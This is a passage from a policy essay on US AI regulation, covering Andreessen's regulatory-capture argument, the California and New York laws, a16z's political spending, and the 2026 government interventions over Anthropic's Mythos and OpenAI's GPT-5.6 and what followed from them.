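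SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI lobbied the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI and Meta spoke approvingly of it. a16z warned that state rules of this kind could hurt startups.

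Anthropic comes closest to fitting Andreessen's theory. It had already published a safety framework, so SB 53 cost it little, while a rival without one would have to spend more. But the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so any advantage would be over other large companies, and the law would do little to keep startups out.

### Do the rules keep newcomers out?

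A rule can protect large companies from smaller competitors even if everyone who supports it is sincere. Suppose complying with a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year, because tests and reports take about the same work whatever the size of the company. A company with $10 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, which might bankrupt it, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.02%.

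Licences also take time. A startup with 18 months of cash that waits nine months for a licence spends half its money before selling anything, while a large company can live off its existing products. This is the best part of Andreessen's argument, and Anderljung and colleagues share the concern. They reply that licensing would cover few companies, and that most startups build applications on other companies' models. If the developer of a model has already dealt with its dangers, those startups have less to worry about.

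Legislators have tried to solve the problem with revenue thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In the example, the $10 million company would pay nothing. A company just above the threshold would pay 0.4% of its revenue. That is still 20 times the share the $10 billion company pays, but it is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

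The threshold relies on revenue, which is a poor measure of danger. In July 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion in a round led by a16z before it had released a product. A company like that can afford to train a powerful model long before it earns $500 million a year. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by giving smaller developers of frontier models some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

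A threshold also doesn't fully protect startups that depend on a large company's open models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers shouldn't release a model openly until doing so appears safe enough, because nobody can take it back. If regulators enforced that strictly, startups might lose free models and have to rent access from the largest companies. New York's and California's laws require disclosure and don't ban open release, so they pose much less of this risk than licensing would.

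### Regulating use instead of development

a16z's answer is that the law should govern how people use AI and leave its development alone. A bank that uses AI to discriminate against borrowers is breaking the law, and so is a criminal who uses it to steal from them. Prosecutors can punish both without asking every developer to predict what customers might do. Startups would have no licence to wait for, and the rules would target people who actually cause harm.

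Prosecuting people who misuse AI works well for most ordinary misuse, but less well when the damage is too great to undo. The threat of prison won't deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. It also does nothing about a model that causes harm without anyone asking it to, because then there is no user to prosecute. Andreessen avoids this problem by insisting that people own and control AI, and that it can no more decide to kill anyone than a toaster can. His case for regulating only use therefore depends on his claim that people control AI, which the doomers dispute.

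The two sides also make different assumptions about how hard it is to build dangerous AI. Andreessen compares AI to air. He thinks that because it is only mathematics and code, controlling its development would take a totalitarian state. Anderljung and colleagues assume that frontier models will continue to need enormous resources, so a regulator could watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. They accept that regulating use and preparing defences might make more sense if millions of people could build such models. For now, both descriptions are partly right. Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, but anyone can copy an open one, and developers of cheaper models keep catching up with last year's frontier.

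### Capture can also weaken regulation

People who favour regulation also worry about capture, but often because they fear it will weaken the rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American rules. The experts mainly worried that companies would get weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers discuss, and ten described companies influencing academic research. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often these efforts succeed.

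*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) offers broader evidence from outside AI. It examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them, and found that businesses' comments influenced the final rules but other people's did not. A techno-optimist could take this as proof that agencies will serve large companies, although the businesses were often asking for lighter rules, and companies that can influence an agency can also lobby a legislature not to regulate them.

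AI makes regulatory capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk is higher when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they don't understand AI ask people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments hire their own experts and that researchers have funding independent of the industry. Without in-house experts, officials would depend on the companies just as much when enforcing Andreessen's bans on harmful uses.

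### Who has the right to decide?

Andreessen warns that a "small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" is deciding how AI may operate. He mainly means people who want to restrict what AI can say, many of whom work for technology companies. As in his attack on unelected experts, he asks who put them in charge, a question that also applies to everyone else with power over AI.

| Who decides | Who gives them power | Who can take it away |
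|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters | Voters at the next election; courts can strike down its laws |
| Agency | The legislature, by passing a law | The legislature; courts can overturn its decisions |
| AI company | Its owners and customers | Owners can replace its managers; customers can leave |
| Investor | The people whose money it manages | Those people, though often only after years |

AI safety researchers don't appear in the table because nobody has authorised them to decide anything. Being right about the danger wouldn't give them that authority. They can advise legislators, as a16z can, but legislators may ignore both.

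A legislature has the best claim to authority over AI, because bystanders can vote too. Texans can't vote in California, although a California law may change the AI they use. That is an argument for Congress to decide, but it doesn't give AI companies authority over Texans. An agency's claim is weaker because its authority comes from the legislature. The claim is weaker still if the law is vague or if the companies it regulates capture the agency, which can also make its regulation worse.

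Anderljung and colleagues cite two American polls in which 52% and 70% of people supported government approval of certain AI systems before release. These results make it hard to portray licensing as something only doomers and chief executives wanted. They don't settle whether licensing is a power grab, because respondents may not have considered the costs and didn't choose a regulator.

Andreessen accepts more public authority than his rhetoric suggests. He writes that "we ban that use", but only a government can do that, and it would need the authority to overrule companies and their customers. He also says that large AI companies should not be "allowed to achieve regulatory capture", which requires someone with the power to stop them. And he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, the companies that own that layer will have power over people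 who never chose them, and will need a better justification for that power than having built the technology first.

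## What happened when these arguments reached government?

Andreessen's case against regulation became a political programme in 2024, and much of it became federal policy after Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025. But in June 2026, Trump's officials began deciding who could use the newest models from two American companies. They had no published criteria for these decisions, so developers faced a less predictable process than the licensing Andreessen had opposed.

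### Little Tech picks a candidate

In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech". Andreessen and Horowitz argued that successful companies try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking rules that newcomers can't meet, and that this leads to monopoly, then slow growth, and finally a politics in which one group gains only by taking from another. As evidence, they pointed out that productivity was growing more slowly than before the 1970s. But they gave little reason to think regulatory capture is the main cause of that slowdown, for which economists have proposed many explanations.

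Little Tech and Big Tech also share more interests than their names suggest. The agenda complains that regulators stop large companies from buying startups, and such sales are a major source of profit for venture firms. Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Although he had opposed government help for startups in 2023, he and Horowitz now wanted a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad.

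Andreessen and Horowitz promised to judge politicians only by their support for Little Tech, "regardless of party". Eleven days later, they backed Trump in a podcast episode titled *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Mike Masnick quotes their reasons in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Techdirt, 2026). They liked Trump's promise to repeal Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but didn't require permission to release a model. Horowitz compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. But he also said, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them."

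They also had a personal grievance. Biden had never met them, and the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was pursuing the cryptocurrency industry, had ignored at least six requests for a meeting. Trump had hosted them for a three-hour dinner at his golf club.

### Deregulation in Washington and a fight with the states

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) recounts. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors, which is the bootlegger half of Andreessen's argument. Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and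 cryptocurrency, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October, when he called its safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker.

Repealing federal rules did not affect state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed blocking state AI regulation for ten years, but Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes growing nervousness within the party. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill, a margin the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined in *AI #123*.

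Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to sue states over their AI laws, according to The Contrarian's *The Great AI Sellout*. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulate AI. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, called the order proof that the White House listened only to "powerful Big Tech CEOs".

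There is a good case for one national rule, since a developer can't easily build a different model for each of fifty states. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so this order relied on lawsuits and money. Congress could have overridden the states, but it had just refused to, almost unanimously. Anyone who objects to unelected experts because nobody authorised them should object to this order for the same reason.

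### Campaign money

a16z had announced in December 2023 that it would support "techno-optimist" candidates. By July 2024 it had given nearly $50 million to political committees, according to Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign group, which spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in their primaries. Dave Karpf's complaint is that a firm claiming to fight for technological progress was mostly paying to protect one of its investments.

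In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign group backed by more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. People who wanted stricter rules also raised money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. So AI companies and their investors paid for a good deal of the advertising on both sides.

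Large pledges didn't always produce an effective campaign. Sacks endorsed another group, Innovation Council Action, which said it would spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that flopped. Political spending also divided a16z's own circle. Miller (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz Faces Backlash Over Political Donations Targeting AI Regulation* that John O'Farrell, the firm's first general partner, publicly criticised it for funding attacks on candidates who want stricter AI regulation.

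### From a phone call to a shutdown

The administration changed course because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At the end of that month, officials blocked the company from giving more organisations access to it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to do this. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have damaged its already poor relations with the government.

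Officials then drafted an order to set a more regular process for such reviews. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with company leaders present, but cancelled about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call that morning from Sacks, who had already left his White House post. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and help China take the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought his side had worsened its own position, because without an agreed process the government would improvise in the next emergency and probably overreact.

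On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It cut the period for government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

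Ten days later, Anthropic received a directive under export control law to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it turned both models off for everyone. An official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

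The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, Amazon had told the government about it, and officials complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't take it seriously enough. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It adds that no safeguard in the industry is perfect, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders had little to weigh against its account because the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

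Two weeks later, Altman told OpenAI staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to reporting quoted by Mowshowitz in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. On 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman announced this publicly as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

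The delay was short and affected only the release. OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 internally and training its successor. Long delays would therefore widen the gap between what AI companies have and what everyone else can use, without slowing the development that worries the doomers.

### How this differs from a licensing law

Suppose Congress required a licence for any model that scores above 70 on a published hacking test. The agency would have to answer each application within 30 days and give reasons, and the company could appeal to a court. A developer could run the test before planning a launch. An official who wanted to punish a critic would have to explain why a model that scored 60 needed a licence, and a judge could overrule the decision.

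In June 2026 companies had none of these protections. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to get approval. Officials without a standard will tend to refuse, because they may be blamed for an attack but rarely for a late product. A refusal is expensive for the developer, which earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a two-month wait uses up a third of it.

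Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress wrote it to restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology, and it sets no standard for deciding which AI models Americans may use. The government had even less legal basis in OpenAI's case, where it simply made a request. OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. Just Security notes that the NSA can use a secret procedure to designate models, after which a few trusted partners might keep privileged access indefinitely. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without public rules voters might never find out if it did.

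Discretion is useful in an emergency. Officials can act within hours, while Congress may take years, and publishing a hacking test could help attackers. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is statutory, transparent and "grounded in technical facts". This comes close to what Hayek's principles would allow.

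Startups do especially badly when officials decide case by case. Sacks could stop an order with a phone call, and Anthropic could fly its staff to Washington to negotiate. A company with ten employees can do neither, but it could read a published rule. In August the administration finished its voluntary framework but didn't publish it, which left smaller AI companies without knowing what it contained, according to Techdirt. The framework reportedly doesn't cover open models, which helps the many startups that build on them.

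### Who was to blame?

Andreessen responded in mid-June with a long post on X that told the story of AI regulation twice, once as the death of the garage startup and once as a triumph of order, safety and an enormous compliance industry. Coinlive, relying on the news service Odaily, describes both versions as satire and says he drew no single conclusion. The post is therefore poor evidence of whether he approved of the shutdown or opposed it.

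Andreessen's later comments are clearer. Ball writes that Andreessen was blaming the government's actions on the people who had warned about AI. Mowshowitz, one of those people, reports that Andreessen told him "you got what you wanted" and then deleted the post. But Mowshowitz had called the new policy "maximally terrible". He compares the accusation to blaming the 2020 lockdowns on people who warned about Covid-19 that January.

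The sequence of events supports Ball and Mowshowitz. Doomers had warned for years while the administration dismissed them, and a draft order leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". Officials changed their minds after they saw what Mythos could do. Years of alarming talk may still have made them quicker to panic over a minor jailbreak. But Mowshowitz argues that opponents of regulation, Andreessen above all, had left the government without the expertise and information it needed to respond more sensibly.

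Masnick accuses Andreessen and Horowitz of inconsistency. They said they backed Trump because Biden would restrict powerful models. Trump then restricted those models far more than Biden had, but Masnick found no sign that the two men regretted their choice. He concludes that they had wanted access to power all along. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* also harshly criticizes the alliance. "Decel" is e/acc's insult for people who want to slow technology down.

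Horowitz said in 2024 that government should regulate once something happened that needed it. A model that could break into important computer systems might qualify, but that would justify a rule about dangerous models, which is different from approving OpenAI's customers one at a time.

Masnick's claim about motives is harder to establish. He relies on the investor Jason Calacanis, who said that Silicon Valley turned on Biden because "Biden didn't return their calls". Calacanis was explaining how business people think in general and said he wasn't giving his own view. Andreessen now has access as a member of the president's council of science advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). That doesn't prove he wanted access more than good policy, because someone who sincerely cared about AI policy would also want the president to listen.

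Verdon's approval of the administration's policy is hard to reconcile with what the administration did in June, because a list of approved customers creates the kind of gap in AI capability he fears most.

### Slowing down by agreement

In September 2026, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and rival chief executives supported him. Sacks answered that companies can slow down without an antitrust waiver or an approval regime.

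He is right that the law lets any AI company stop training new models tomorrow. But a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that carry on, so each may keep going even if it would prefer that they all slowed down. They could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. That ban exists for good reason, because companies that promise not to outdo each other can also charge more for what they already sell. A waiver would let them make such an agreement, and an approval regime could bind a company that refused to join.

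Rival chief executives who support a slowdown may be frightened of what they are building, or they may want to protect their lead, as Andreessen's theory of bootleggers predicts. A slowdown that also kept smaller competitors from catching up would suggest self-interest. If the leaders accepted limits that applied only to the most powerful models, and let outsiders enforce them, they would be giving up something of value. Sacks's answer avoids the risk of a cartel, but it leaves bystanders relying on each company's willingness to fall behind.

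### The accord and the midterms

On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

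The accord is more open than the June interventions, since the public at least knows the deadlines and who has to meet them. It also burdens only large companies, not startups. But Congress didn't pass it, and because it is voluntary, bystanders have no obvious way to make a company honour it. If the government later favours signatories, they will start to resemble the club of "government-blessed AI vendors" that Andreessen warned about in 2023.

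Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Transformer's November analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are weak evidence that Americans chose one AI policy over another, because a group can do well by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

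Elections show who may hold office more clearly than what voters think of each decision. Trump campaigned in 2024 on repealing Biden's order and won, so he had a strong claim to repeal it. He had not asked voters to let his officials approve a company's customers in secret, and his own order in June disclaimed any power to require licences. Winning gave him the right to make many decisions that voters hadn't considered, but only within the law, and voters can't hold him to account for decisions they never hear about.

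The midterms let voters, including those who have never bought anything from an AI company, take control of Congress away from the president's party. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, can hold hearings on the June interventions and write the licensing or disclosure law that the previous one did not. To enact it, Democrats will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
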